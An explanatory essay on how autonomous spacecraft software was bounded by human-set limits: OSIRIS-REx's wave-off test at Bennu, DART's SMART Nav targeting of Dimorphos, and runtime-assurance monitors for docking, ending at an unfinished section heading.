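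Building the catalogue took a lot of work on the ground. *Ground Testing of Digital Terrain Models* (2022) found that terrain shape alone was not enough for reliable matching, because variations in surface brightness contributed so much. *The Use of Digital Terrain Models for Natural Feature Tracking* (2022) reports that, for the last stage, the team added a detailed model of the sampling site made from lidar scans taken in orbit, and that the software used this model to predict when and where the spacecraft would touch the surface.

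### Predicting better than steering

Before launch, the expected delivery error was 17 to 20 metres in simulations with randomly varied errors. This was a bound of three standard deviations, which should contain nearly every outcome. By early 2020, Berry and colleagues had reduced it to 8.1 metres for Nightingale by using feature tracking and better models of the spacecraft's thrusters and orbit. That was still too large for the team to be sure of missing the boulders.

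However, the spacecraft could predict its contact point much more precisely than it could control it. After the last burn it was falling freely, and each new image improved its estimate of where it would touch down. The navigation team expected the final prediction to be accurate to 1.27 metres, again at three standard deviations. The spacecraft could therefore attempt a site it might miss, if it backed away whenever the predicted contact point was unsafe.

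The descent took about four and a half hours. The table follows the timeline in NASA's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020), with heights from Berry and colleagues.

| Planned time before contact | Height | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours 21 minutes | In orbit, about 1 km from Bennu's centre | The spacecraft leaves orbit |
| 23 minutes | Just before the 125 m point | Feature tracking predicts the position and speed at 125 m and corrects the next two burns |
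| 22 minutes | 125 m | The first burn starts a steep descent |
| 11 minutes | About 50 m | The second burn slows the descent and matches Bennu's rotation |
| 9 minutes | Below 50 m | The software predicts the contact point |
| 1 minute | 5 m | The software tests the prediction against the hazard map, and the spacecraft continues or waves off |

Until the burn at 125 metres, the spacecraft would have missed Bennu if its thrusters had failed to fire. After that burn, it had to fire its thrusters to retreat safely.

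The team drew the hazard map on the ground and loaded it onto the spacecraft. Engineers had calculated that the spacecraft might tip by as much as 25 degrees on contact, so they marked every place where it could then strike a boulder or a slope, either while tipping or while backing away. The software had to combine this map with an uncertain prediction. If *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability density of the contact point, and *H*(*x*, *y*) is 1 on hazardous ground and 0 elsewhere, the probability of an unsafe contact is

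$$P_{\text{unsafe}} = \iint p(x,y)\,H(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

If this exceeded a stored threshold, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters at 5 metres and leave. Otherwise it would keep falling.

The maps the team used to compare sites show the result of this test for every possible contact point. Red marks hazards, and yellow marks safe ground so close to a hazard that a predicted contact there would still cause a wave-off. Green marks ground free of hazards. Pink marks hazards too small to raise the calculated probability above the threshold. The spacecraft would continue even if it were heading straight for one of these, a risk the team was prepared to accept.

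Berry and colleagues set each site's threshold so that the total probability of an unsafe contact across the site was 0.5 per cent, which left some margin below the mission's required limit of 1 per cent. Burns and Lauretta report that, with maps drawn to the 0.5 per cent limit, the chance of an abort at Nightingale was less than 8 per cent.

### The choice between Nightingale and Osprey

The team had started with fifty regions of interest and scored them on four factors: deliverability (how accurately the spacecraft could reach a site), safety (whether it could touch the ground and leave unharmed), sampleability (how much material the head was expected to collect) and scientific value, which had the lowest priority. By late 2019 the two leading sites were Nightingale and Osprey, and each was better on a different factor.

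An abort was about ten times less likely at Osprey than at Nightingale, so the spacecraft was more likely to reach the surface at Osprey on its first attempt. But Nightingale had more of the fine material that the collecting head needed. In *Assessing the Sampleability of Bennu's Surface*, Walsh, Bierhaus and colleagues (2022) explain that the head could take in only particles up to about 2 centimetres across, and that a rock wider than its 21-centimetre opening could block it completely. They predicted the collected mass with a formula fitted to laboratory tests of the head on different particle mixtures and at different tilts. The mission required a site with at least an 80 per cent chance of yielding 60 grams per attempt.

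The chance of success on the first attempt is the chance of reaching the surface multiplied by the chance of collecting enough once there. Taking round figures of 8 per cent for an abort at Nightingale and 0.8 per cent at Osprey, Nightingale is the better choice when

$$0.92\,q_N > 0.992\,q_O$$

where *q* is the chance that a contact yields enough material. If Osprey's *q* were 80 per cent, Nightingale's would have to be above about 86 per cent. So a fairly small advantage in sampleability would outweigh the extra aborts, but only for someone who believed the sampleability estimates.

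The planning board split on roughly this point. The majority preferred Nightingale because a contact there was more likely to collect enough material. A minority preferred Osprey because they thought any contact would probably collect enough, whatever the sampleability model predicted. Their case was reasonable, since the model depended on assumptions about Bennu's soil that nobody could check before the spacecraft touched it.

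The majority's case was stronger because a doubtful sample would be hard to judge. Cameras could show only part of the material through the head's mesh. The plan was to weigh the sample by spinning the spacecraft with its arm out, but nobody had tried this on a real sample. A first contact would also probably disturb the landmarks that the spacecraft needed for a second attempt at the same place. Lauretta and Burns both chose Nightingale, and headquarters agreed.

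With the wave-off rule in place, the boulders at Nightingale mostly increased the chance of an abandoned attempt rather than a wrecked spacecraft. People could weigh that risk against the prospect of a better sample. Restricting what the spacecraft might do therefore let the team accept a more dangerous site.

### What a threshold costs

An invented example shows how the choice of threshold works. Suppose that 92 per cent of predicted contacts fall on cells with no risk of damage, 5 per cent fall on cells with a 0.3 per cent risk, and 3 per cent fall on cells with a 10 per cent risk. Suppose also that the predictions are perfect and that backing away is always safe. Without a wave-off rule, the total risk of damage is

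$$0.05 \times 0.003 + 0.03 \times 0.10 = 0.00315$$

or 0.315 per cent. A rule that breaks off whenever the predicted cell's risk exceeds 0.5 per cent removes the 10 per cent cells and keeps the 0.3 per cent cells. A threshold of 0.2 per cent removes both.

| Threshold | Descents broken off | Risk of damage per descent |
|---|---|---|
| No wave-off | 0% | 0.315% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 0.015% |
| 0.2% | 8% | 0% |

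With the 0.5 per cent threshold, the spacecraft would abort 300 of 10,000 descents and prevent 30 cases of damage, or one for every 10 aborts. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 per cent would cause another 500 aborts and prevent 1.5 more cases, or one for every 333 additional aborts. People have to judge whether that is worth doing, based on how bad they consider an abort compared with a damaged spacecraft.

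Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues note in *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG* that at Bennu, thruster exhaust from a retreat at 5 metres could have disturbed the sampling site and forced the team to use the backup, Osprey. Enos gives January 2021 as the earliest date for an attempt there. An abort might therefore have delayed sampling by nearly three months and left the team with a site that had less of the material it wanted.

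Under the *C*/*L* rule, a threshold of 0.5 per cent on each descent implies that an abort is one two-hundredth as bad as losing the spacecraft. A mission that judged an abort to be one-twentieth as bad would choose 5 per cent. In the invented example the two thresholds have the same effect, because no cell has a risk between 0.5 and 5 per cent. On a map with many cells in that range, they would make the spacecraft behave quite differently. Berry and colleagues took their figure from the mission's 1 per cent requirement and not from an estimate of how bad an abort would be, but the requirement already reflected somebody's judgement about acceptable loss.

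It also matters which quantity the number limits, because two engineers could approve "a 0.5 per cent threshold" while expecting the spacecraft to behave differently. Burns and Lauretta describe 0.5 per cent as a threshold for the likelihood of damage to the spacecraft, which a reader could take to mean the limit for each descent. Berry and colleagues use it as the limit on the total over the whole site, from which they derived a separate threshold for the onboard test. The total for the invented map is 0.315 per cent, so a 0.5 per cent limit on the total would require no wave-offs. If the same limit applied to each predicted contact, the spacecraft would break off 3 per cent of descents.

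### When the estimate is wrong

Predictions contain errors, so the spacecraft will sometimes break off a safe descent and sometimes continue a dangerous one. Suppose that, in the invented example with the 0.5 per cent threshold, it wrongly waves off 2.5 per cent of the descents heading for safe cells and fails to wave off a tenth of those heading for the 10 per cent cells. The share of descents broken off rises from 3 to 5 per cent. The risk of damage triples, from 0.015 to 0.045 per cent, even though the missed wave-offs make up only 0.3 per cent of all descents.

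The OSIRIS-REx rule allowed for random error because the software tested the whole spread of likely contact points, which produced the yellow cells. An uncertainty of 1.27 metres at three standard deviations means a standard deviation of about 0.42 metres. If the error follows a bell curve and the edge of the hazard is straight, the chance of crossing the edge falls to 0.5 per cent at about 1.1 metres from it. A spacecraft with a 0.5 per cent threshold would back away from any predicted contact point closer to the edge than that. In a circular safe area 4 metres in radius, only about half the area would be left for contact. If the uncertainty doubled, only about a fifth would be left, so poor navigation would make the spacecraft abandon more attempts even if it never caused an accident.

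An error that the software does not include in its uncertainty is more dangerous. Suppose a mistake in the catalogue shifts every estimate by 2 metres, and the software predicts a contact 1.5 metres inside the safe area when the spacecraft is heading for a point half a metre outside it. The software would calculate a risk of about 0.02 per cent, so the spacecraft would continue even if the threshold were tightened from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent. Readings from a separate sensor might reveal the shift, but OSIRIS-REx's processor could not run its guidance lidar and feature tracking at the same time. Getzandanner and colleagues recommend that future missions use both.

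### What happened at Bennu

On 20 October 2020, the software calculated a zero per cent probability of unsafe contact, and the spacecraft kept descending past 5 metres. *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* (Norman, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the spacecraft touched Bennu within 1 metre of the target. Contact was 3.5 centimetres from the predicted place and 1.4 seconds from the predicted time.

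This is strong evidence that the prediction worked in that day's conditions, but much weaker evidence about the threshold. We Report Space's *OSIRIS-REx To Attempt TAG of Asteroid Bennu* (2020) put the chance of an abort that day at less than 6 per cent, so the spacecraft would probably have descended without one at almost any reasonable setting. It never had to back away from a hazard at 5 metres.

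The collecting head also sank up to about half a metre into the ground and threw up a large shower of particles, which the team had not expected. The hazard map marked only terrain that could strike the spacecraft, so it would not have marked soft ground even if that had been dangerous.

The mission team soon had to set aside a rule of its own, agreed in advance, to stow the sample if it was more than 90 per cent confident that the sample exceeded 60 grams. The planned weighing had an uncertainty of 45 grams at three standard deviations, or 15 grams at one, so a reading above 80 grams would have satisfied the rule. But images taken two days after the contact showed material escaping past a flap that a rock had wedged open. Moving the arm made the leak worse, and weighing the sample would have meant spinning the whole spacecraft. The leaders cancelled the weighing and went straight to stowing,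 with headquarters' agreement. The capsule brought 121.6 grams to Earth in September 2023, about twice the requirement.

The leaders could abandon their 80-gram rule because they saw that following it would destroy some of what it was meant to protect. At 5 metres above Bennu, the spacecraft had no comparable way to tell if its rule no longer fitted the situation. The people who wrote the rule had to foresee the relevant dangers, which they could do only after seeing the asteroid.

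The spacecraft left Earth in 2016 without the hazard-map test, which engineers added as a software patch after mapping had shown where the boulders were. The original software could check only whether the predicted contact was too far from the centre of the site, to guard against a gross navigation failure. That check would have been adequate in a smooth circle 50 metres wide.

The patch let the team base the limits on measured terrain, but it also meant that the spacecraft's authority changed after the pre-launch reviews were over. Outside experts reviewed the feature tracking, and the team flew two rehearsals before the attempt. None of the four decisions named before launch was specifically about new flight software. However, NASA headquarters had to agree to the choice of site, and the case for Nightingale depended on the spacecraft being able to back away from the site's boulders.

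## When the spacecraft must find its own target

OSIRIS-REx reached Bennu almost two years before it tried to touch the surface, so its team had time to map the sampling site and load the map onto the spacecraft. DART's target, Dimorphos, was chosen years ahead, but nobody had seen the asteroid clearly, and the software had to find it during the approach. Radar measurements put the asteroid's diameter at about 150 metres, while telescope measurements of the system's changing brightness suggested 171. According to Daly and colleagues, scientists knew little about its shape or surface until DART's camera took close-up pictures.

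Unlike a sampling probe, DART could not back away and try again. In an early design study, Atchison and colleagues estimated that a spacecraft that missed would need to change its speed by about 466 metres per second to get a second chance two years later. DART launched with enough hydrazine for a change of about 55 metres per second, according to Adams, Chabot and colleagues (2023), *Final Technical Report to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration*. Foust, in *Applied planetary science*, mentions the experimental ion engine on board as another option, but a power-system anomaly had ruled out using it again after a brief demonstration.

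### Handing over a spacecraft aimed at the wrong asteroid

Navigators at JPL steered DART until the day before impact. In *Navigating to Obliteration*, Bellerose, Bhaskaran and colleagues (2023) explain that the pre-launch estimate of Didymos's orbit was so uncertain that DART would have missed if the navigators had relied on it. During the last month, the navigators combined radio tracking with pictures from the spacecraft's camera, which moved their estimate of the asteroid's position by about 30 kilometres.

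Each adjustment to DART's orientation also pushed it slightly off course, because it turned with thrusters rather than reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that most spacecraft use. The navigators had allowed for these pushes but assumed they would average out to zero. Instead they added up, and DART drifted steadily away from its planned path. About nine days before impact, engineers changed the software that controlled the thrusters, which cut the drift by a factor of ten.

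The navigators had to aim DART at Didymos, the larger asteroid, with an uncertainty of less than 15 kilometres at one standard deviation. Their last burn, a day before impact, changed DART's speed by 5.7 centimetres per second and moved the predicted arrival point by about 3.5 kilometres. The remaining error was about 200 metres at three standard deviations. Didymos is more than 700 metres wide, so DART would probably have hit it without further steering.

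SMART Nav therefore took over a spacecraft that was on course to hit the wrong asteroid. In *DART Guidance & Control, System Performance, and Challenges*, Richman, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe the handover as a simple switch in the control software. It changed the source of burn commands from the ground to SMART Nav, but not how the thrusters carried them out.

### From an image to a burn

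The camera took one picture a second, and SMART Nav processed each one in five steps. The first, which the engineers called blobbing, found groups of adjoining lit pixels. The second calculated the centre, brightness and size of each blob. Next, the targeting software compared the blobs with those in earlier images, allowing for changes in the spacecraft's orientation, and chose one to follow.

In the fourth step, a guidance filter estimated how far DART would miss the chosen blob and the uncertainty in that estimate, updating both with each new measurement. In the last step, the manoeuvre logic determined whether to fire the thrusters and for how long.

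The hardest part was choosing which blob in the image to target. When SMART Nav took over, DART was about 90,000 kilometres away and each pixel covered some 440 metres, so the centres of the two asteroids were at most three pixels apart. Dimorphos was still too faint to detect. *DART Mission* (Adams, Smith and colleagues, 2023) shows that by 68 minutes before impact, Didymos was 8 pixels across and Dimorphos was 2.

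For the first few hours, the software aimed at the brightest or largest blob, which was Didymos. Once a second blob appeared, it had to switch to the smaller one, which might not be Dimorphos. Engineers interviewed in *SMART Nav* describe simulations in which a shadow across Didymos made it look like two blobs, and the spacecraft picked the wrong one. There was also a slight chance that Didymos had an even smaller, undiscovered moon.

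So the targeting software also used position. Chen, Jensenius and colleagues, in *NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) SMART Nav*, call its test the targeting inclusion area, a region of the image in which the target ought to be. It worked as a gate for deciding which detections belonged to which track. The software went through three states:

| State | Where the inclusion area came from |
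|---|---|
| Locking | Predicted positions of the two asteroids relative to each other |
| Locked | The same predictions |
| Precision locked | The guidance filter's own estimate of where Dimorphos was |

Chen and colleagues do not give the numerical conditions for moving from one state to the next. Bellerose and colleagues describe part of the rule, which is that DART turned towards Dimorphos when the moonlet's brightness passed a threshold.

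The predicted positions came from years of work on the ground, where astronomers timed the small dips in brightness as Dimorphos passed in front of Didymos and behind it. These timings let them predict Dimorphos's position in its orbit at impact to within 6.6 degrees, at three standard deviations. On an orbit 1,180 metres in radius, that is about 136 metres, or roughly one pixel when DART first detected the moonlet. A fragment of Didymos or an undiscovered moon could have been mistaken for Dimorphos only if it had appeared close to the predicted position.

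### What a late correction costs

The guidance filter's main output was the zero-effort miss, the distance by which the spacecraft would miss if it applied no more thrust. If **r** is the target's position relative to the spacecraft, **v** is its relative velocity, and *t*<sub>go</sub> is the time left until closest approach, then

$$\mathbf{ZEM} = \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\,t_{\text{go}}$$

A sideways push now has the whole remaining time to build up into a sideways shift, so the change of speed that removes the miss is roughly

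$$\Delta v \approx \frac{|\mathbf{ZEM}|}{t_{\text{go}}}$$

A 5-kilometre miss costs about 1.4 metres per second to correct an hour before impact, and about 33 metres per second at 150 seconds.

The formula treats the push as instantaneous, but DART's thrusters were very weak for a spacecraft of its mass. Bellerose and colleagues give the size of its main turn towards Dimorphos as about 45 centimetres per second. If this was the first burn in Chen and colleagues' record, which lasted 10 minutes and 25 seconds, the acceleration was about 0.72 millimetres per second squared, less than a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity. At that rate, a change of 33 metres per second would take almost 13 hours. A spacecraft that thrusts sideways continuously from time *t*<sub>0</sub> before impact until a cut-off at *t*<sub>c</sub> can shift its arrival point by

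$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(t_0^2 - t_c^2)$$

The table applies both formulas to DART, with its cut-off at 150 seconds.

| Time before impact | Speed change to remove a 5 km miss | Farthest possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours 5 minutes | 0.34 m/s | 78 km |
| 1 hour | 1.4 m/s | 4.7 km |
| 50 minutes | 1.7 m/s | 3.2 km |
| 30 minutes | 2.8 m/s | 1.2 km |
| 10 minutes | 8.3 m/s | 0.12 km |
| 150 seconds | 33 m/s | None |

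The last column helps to explain why SMART Nav started so early and aimed at Didymos first. Suppose DART had been 15 kilometres off, the most the navigators' requirement allowed. If the software had waited for Dimorphos to appear, an hour or so before impact, the thrusters could not have made up the distance. By steering towards Didymos for the first three hours, it could remove most of the error and leave only the short move to Dimorphos.

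Switching targets from Didymos to Dimorphos meant shifting DART's path by about 1.2 kilometres, the distance between the asteroids' centres. DART could easily do this from 50 minutes out, but from 30 minutes out it would have needed to thrust almost continuously. At 20 minutes, even a correct lock on Dimorphos would have come too late for DART to hit it.

Waiting does make measurements of the miss much better, because each pixel covered about 90 metres at 50 minutes before impact and about 18 metres at 10 minutes. If the filter estimates a miss of 100 metres with an uncertainty of 300 metres, a burn may correct an error that does not exist, and a later burn may have to undo it. Richman and colleagues list the four quantities that the manoeuvre logic used to make this trade-off: the projected miss, its uncertainty, the remaining propellant and the time to impact.

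### Proportional navigation

The method behind the filter comes from missile guidance, and sailors use the same idea to avoid collisions. If another ship gets closer but its compass bearing does not change, the two ships are going to collide. Any two objects closing at constant velocities will meet if the direction of the line of sight between them stays fixed, however far apart they are.

Proportional navigation steers to stop the line of sight from turning. In its standard form the commanded sideways acceleration is

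$$a = N\,V_c\,\dot{\lambda}$$

where *V*<sub>c</sub> is the closing speed, λ̇ is the rate at which the line of sight turns, and *N* is a constant that engineers choose, usually between 3 and 5. For small angles, the turning rate depends on the zero-effort miss:

$$\dot{\lambda} \approx \frac{\text{ZEM}}{V_c\,t_{\text{go}}^2} \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \approx \frac{N \cdot \text{ZEM}}{t_{\text{go}}^2}$$

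With *N* = 3, correcting a miss of 1.18 kilometres 50 minutes before impact requires an acceleration of about 0.4 millimetres per second squared, which DART could manage. Correcting the same miss at 17 minutes requires about 3.4, nearly five times what its thrusters could deliver. DART had no fins or air to push against, as a missile does when it turns hard near the end, so its software used the same geometry but planned separate burns, the largest of them early.

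Atchison and colleagues chose this approach because the spacecraft did not have to calculate the orbit of Dimorphos on board. Their filter assumed that the target moved in a straight line and treated the curve of its orbit as noise. This simplification made the filter robust but wasted some propellant, since a more complex method could have predicted where Dimorphos was going. Deep Impact, a NASA probe that hit a much larger comet in 2005, had used the more complex method. Its software calculated the comet's orbit and made three burns at times people had set in advance.

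In an early simulation of DART, Atchison and colleagues started the spacecraft 20 kilometres off target and made the sensor noise ten times worse without adjusting the filter. The spacecraft still hit, after a first burn of 4.9 metres per second 74 minutes before impact. But the filter's uncertainty estimate was too small throughout because it was based on the original noise level. The simulated spacecraft could also change course more than the real one, which weighed nearly twice as much and could have shifted its arrival point by only about 7 kilometres with 74 minutes left.

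Fifty minutes before impact, if the spacecraft is on course to miss by 1.18 kilometres, the line of sight turns by only about 0.02 microradians per second, so Dimorphos would take almost four minutes to drift by one pixel. To detect this drift, the software had to get the camera's orientation from a separate sensor, the star tracker. Richman and colleagues found in flight that a heater was warping the structure between the two instruments in a 30-minute cycle. If such a cycle swung the camera by 10 microradians either way, about two pixels, it would produce a false turning rate of up to 0.035 microradians per second, more than the real one. The engineers changed the software to switch the heater much faster, and the alignment stabilised.

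### The limits on SMART Nav's authority

SMART Nav controlled the spacecraft's path for four hours, but it had few options at any given moment.

| What people limited | How |
|---|---|
| Target | The software followed Didymos, then Dimorphos, and used predicted positions to decide which detections counted |
| Change of target | Dimorphos first had to pass the tests for a lock |
| Fuel | The manoeuvre logic sized burns with the remaining propellant in mind |
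| Pointing | The camera had to face the asteroid, the antenna Earth and the solar panels the Sun |
| Time | Steering began 4 hours 5 minutes before impact and ended 2.5 minutes before it |

Fuel limited DART less than the team had expected. The seven hydrazine burns that navigators commanded produced a total velocity change of about 7 metres per second, and Bellerose and colleagues report that the spacecraft approached Didymos with much more propellant than planned. Its low thrust was a tighter limit, and no software setting could change that.

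People kept some power to intervene. The team had prepared 21 contingency plans. SpaceNews reported before the impact that these included changing the camera's settings if Dimorphos was too dim and telling the spacecraft to aim at a different object. Under another plan, if DART missed, it would save its data about what had gone wrong, then conserve propellant while the team looked for an object it could return to.

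SpaceNews says that the controllers could send commands until the final minutes, while *SMART Nav* puts the point of no return half an hour before impact. Both may be right, because a command sent ten minutes before impact would still have reached the spacecraft, but by then the thrusters could have moved its arrival point by only about 120 metres, a tenth of the distance between the asteroids. An order to change asteroids could have worked only until about half an hour before impact.

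### The last four hours

SMART Nav did not fire the thrusters to change course for more than three hours after the handover, because the navigators had aimed DART so well that no correction was worth making. Chen and colleagues report that DART made no manoeuvre until it had locked on to Dimorphos, and that the same thing had happened in about 14 per cent of the simulated runs.

| Time before impact | Event |
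|---|---|
| 4 hours 5 minutes | SMART Nav takes over and aims at Didymos |
| 73 minutes | It first detects Dimorphos |
| 68 minutes | It begins its final stable track of Dimorphos |
| 50 minutes | It starts steering towards Dimorphos |
| 2.5 minutes | It stops steering, about 920 km away |
| 0 | Impact |

DART had a stable track of its target for 18 minutes before it turned. Moving the arrival point by 1.18 kilometres would have taken a velocity change of about 0.29 metres per second at 68 minutes before impact, and took about 0.39 at 50 minutes. The delay added only about 10 centimetres per second and let the software gather over a thousand more images before it steered towards the second blob.

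A velocity change of 45 centimetres per second, spread over ten minutes and centred about 45 minutes before impact, shifts the arrival point by 1.2 kilometres, which matches the distance between the centres of Didymos and Dimorphos.

DART manoeuvred for a total of 28 minutes and 48 seconds, about 60 per cent of the time between the turn and the cut-off. The length of the first burn was typical of the simulated runs in which the spacecraft had also waited for a lock, and the projected miss stayed well within the simulated range. This is good evidence that the simulations modelled the guidance correctly. A single flight is weak evidence for the estimated 14 per cent chance of waiting, because it would look the same if the true chance were 5 or 40 per cent.

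In the last few minutes, shadows on the rough surface of Dimorphos produced extra blobs in the images, and the software formed stable tracks on some of them. By then a mistake could do little harm, because with six minutes left the thrusters could move the arrival point by no more than about 40 metres.

Chen and colleagues calculate that DART struck 1.73 metres from the centre of the sunlit part of Dimorphos. The impact was 25 metres from the centre of the whole body, so almost all of that offset came from aiming at the lit area. Better steering would have brought the impact at most a couple of metres closer.

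### Hitting the wrong asteroid perfectly

If SMART Nav had stayed locked on to Didymos, the thrusters would still have responded correctly, the projected miss would have shrunk to almost nothing, and DART would have hit the centre of the blob it was tracking. The flight would have been a success by the measure SMART Nav was built to reduce, even though DART had hit the wrong asteroid.

Hitting Didymos instead of Dimorphos would have failed as a deflection test, because the mission required a 73-second change in Dimorphos's orbital period. Didymos has about 130 times the mass of Dimorphos, so if it had simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, the period would have changed by only a few seconds. Even if ejected rock had multiplied the push as much as it did at Dimorphos, the change would have been less than 20 seconds.

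NASA had unambiguously fixed the target as the secondary member of the Didymos system, and nothing on board could change that. But a camera cannot measure whether a body is the secondary member. The software had brightness, size and position in the image, and engineers had to judge which values of these would identify the right body. Everyone agreed on the target, which was a decision about the mission's purpose, but the software still had to infer from the evidence which body it was, and that inference could be wrong.

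Image noise moves the impact by a few metres, and the filter includes this error in its uncertainty. Locking onto the wrong body moves the impact by more than a kilometre, but the filter's uncertainty stays small because the filter only estimates the distance to whichever blob it is given. Peter Ericksen, who ran many of the simulations, recalls in *SMART Nav* that early problems were usually "an all-or-nothing deal", in which every run hit Dimorphos or every run missed.

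Treating the recognition settings as routine adjustments is risky. If engineers had set the brightness threshold too high, for example, DART could have kept aiming at Didymos until it was too late to turn. Any setting that can change which object the spacecraft hits deserves the same review as the choice of target.

The controllers could check the software's choice of target themselves. Their displays compared the measured size of each blob with the sizes expected for Didymos and Dimorphos, and Johns Hopkins APL said before the impact that the team would also watch the blobs' brightness and how consistently the software identified them. If the software had followed a blob much too large for Dimorphos, a controller could have noticed and ordered a change of target in time. The check was not fully independent, because the controllers and the software used the same camera, and an error in the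 predicted orbit of Dimorphos could have misled both.

Daly and colleagues conclude from the impact that a spacecraft can intercept an asteroid less than a kilometre wide without an earlier mission to scout it. The flight supports this for Dimorphos, whose orbit astronomers had worked out from observations going back to 2003, and whose shape turned out to be a fairly simple, slightly flattened ball. A single asteroid would be easier in one respect, because the spacecraft could not confuse it with a companion. An asteroid with a moon still undiscovered when the spacecraft arrives would be harder, because people could not have loaded a predicted position for the moon and might not have decided which of the two bodies to hit.

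## Building monitors and automatic aborts

DART's controllers had time to check the software's choice of asteroid and order a change if needed. When a spacecraft is a few metres from a space station, there may be only seconds to stop a bad command, so the check has to run on board. Engineers call this runtime assurance. A monitor examines the main controller's commands or predicts the spacecraft's path, and replaces or changes any command that would break a safety limit.

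The monitor needs a model of the vehicle's motion and a list of limits, but not the main controller's logic. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, engineers can therefore verify a fairly simple monitor thoroughly and let it supervise a controller too complicated to verify to the same standard. They also don't have to repeat that work whenever the controller changes. The monitor's safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model and measurements.

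### A limit that leaves room to stop

During an approach, the spacecraft must not hit its target, so the monitor has to act while there is still room to stop. Testing only whether the spacecraft has hit the target would be useless, because a spacecraft 1 metre away and closing at 1.5 metres per second would pass the test but could no longer avoid a collision.

For an approach in a straight line, the room needed is the stopping distance. If the spacecraft closes at speed *v*, takes a time *t*<sub>r</sub> to react and then brakes with acceleration *a*, it needs

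$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The monitor triggers braking when the distance to the target falls to *d*<sub>stop</sub>. The table is based on an assumed reaction time of 2 seconds and an assumed deceleration of 0.05 metres per second squared.

| Closing speed | Travel while reacting | Travel while braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 m/s | 0.14 m | 0.05 m | 0.19 m |
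| 0.3 m/s | 0.6 m | 0.9 m | 1.5 m |
| 0.9 m/s | 1.8 m | 8.1 m | 9.9 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 3.0 m | 22.5 m | 25.5 m |

Because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, even a modest underestimate of the speed can make the monitor trigger much too late. Suppose the spacecraft is closing at 1.5 metres per second but its software estimates 0.9. The monitor will not trigger until the target is 9.9 metres away, and the spacecraft will hit it at about 1.25 metres per second.

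A docking craft has to touch its target, so a rule that always required it to stop before contact would prevent docking. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, use a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches but never reaches zero. In their example, the limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.0041 metres per second for every metre of distance. That allows 4.3 metres per second at 1 kilometre, 0.61 at 100 metres and 0.2 at contact.

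### Stored limits and predicted paths

A monitor can test a command in two ways. The first, an explicit test, puts the state estimate into a stored formula, such as Dunlap and colleagues' speed limit. This takes little computing and people can review it line by line, but someone must first find a formula that describes all the safe states, which becomes difficult when limits on speed, position, fuel and pointing interact.

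An implicit test instead simulates what would happen if a backup controller took over now. The monitor lets the main controller continue only while the simulated path stays within the limits. The simulation cannot run forever, so it should end in a state that the spacecraft can maintain indefinitely. A car can stop, but for a spacecraft near its target, Dunlap and colleagues use parking orbits, which are closed ellipses around the target that the spacecraft can follow without using fuel.

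One study compared four monitors on a simulated docking that began almost 10 kilometres out, with a main controller that ignored the speed limits. All four monitors kept the spacecraft within the limits. The two that predicted paths needed 11 and 13 times as much computing as the simplest explicit monitor, even though they looked only 5 seconds ahead. Five seconds was enough to enforce speed limits but would not be enough to show that the spacecraft could stop, since a 12-kilogram craft with 1 newton of thrust needs two minutes to stop from 10 metres per second. Looking further ahead takes more computing and makes the prediction more sensitive to errors.

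### Taking over or adjusting the command

Having found an unsafe command, the monitor can switch to the backup controller or alter the command. The altering kind, often called a filter, looks for the permitted command closest to the one the main controller wanted:

$$\text{choose } u \text{ to minimise } \lVert u - u_{\text{wanted}} \rVert^2 \quad\text{while}\quad \dot{h} + \gamma h \ge 0$$

Here *h* is the remaining safety margin, ḣ is its rate of change, and *γ* is a constant that engineers choose. The condition lets the margin shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller. If *γ* is 0.1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 1 metre per second, and a margin of 1 metre by at most 10 centimetres per second.

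Thrusters change speed rather than position, so a filter also has to allow for braking. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) does this by subtracting the braking distance, a term of the form *v*²/2*a*, from the margin. In the paper's simulations, filters keep a servicing craft inside a cone-shaped corridor and outside a safety sphere while it approaches a tumbling satellite. Other filters limit the craft's pointing and the motion of its robotic arm. The filters treat the forces between these systems as known and add no margin for errors in them, so a real craft would need a very good model of those forces or a larger margin.

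Switching is simpler, and operators can learn in advance what the backup will do. But a switching monitor generally handles only one or a few limits at a time and can be more conservative, as Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) note in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. It may also flip back and forth between the main controller and the backup. This happened with one of Dunlap and colleagues' monitors when the backup moved the craft away from a limit and the main controller drove it straight back.

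Engineers can prevent this by latching the switch, so that the backup keeps control until the spacecraft meets a separate release condition or a person returns control. A latched switch is the better choice for an abort near a crewed station, because a main controller that has steered the craft out of its corridor should not regain control 2 seconds later. A filter suits smaller corrections, such as slowing an approach that is slightly too fast.

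### The cost of acting too early

A monitor could prevent every collision by aborting every approach, but then no approach would succeed, so its designers have to decide how late it may act. A clear example from aviation is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and, if that path comes too close to the terrain, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn and was diving towards the Arizona desert.

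The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with pilots. The system would protect nobody if pilots switched it off after a false alarm. To measure interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

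Even on an uncrewed cargo ship, an unnecessary abort wastes propellant and requires another approach, and repeated ones would tempt operators to loosen the limits. The number of interventions also helps people judge the main controller. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) treats their frequency as relevant when comparing whole systems. A controller that reaches the docking port only because a monitor keeps correcting it is worse than one that gets there unaided, although both would count as successes if people recorded only the dockings.

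### Paths that miss if the thrusters stop

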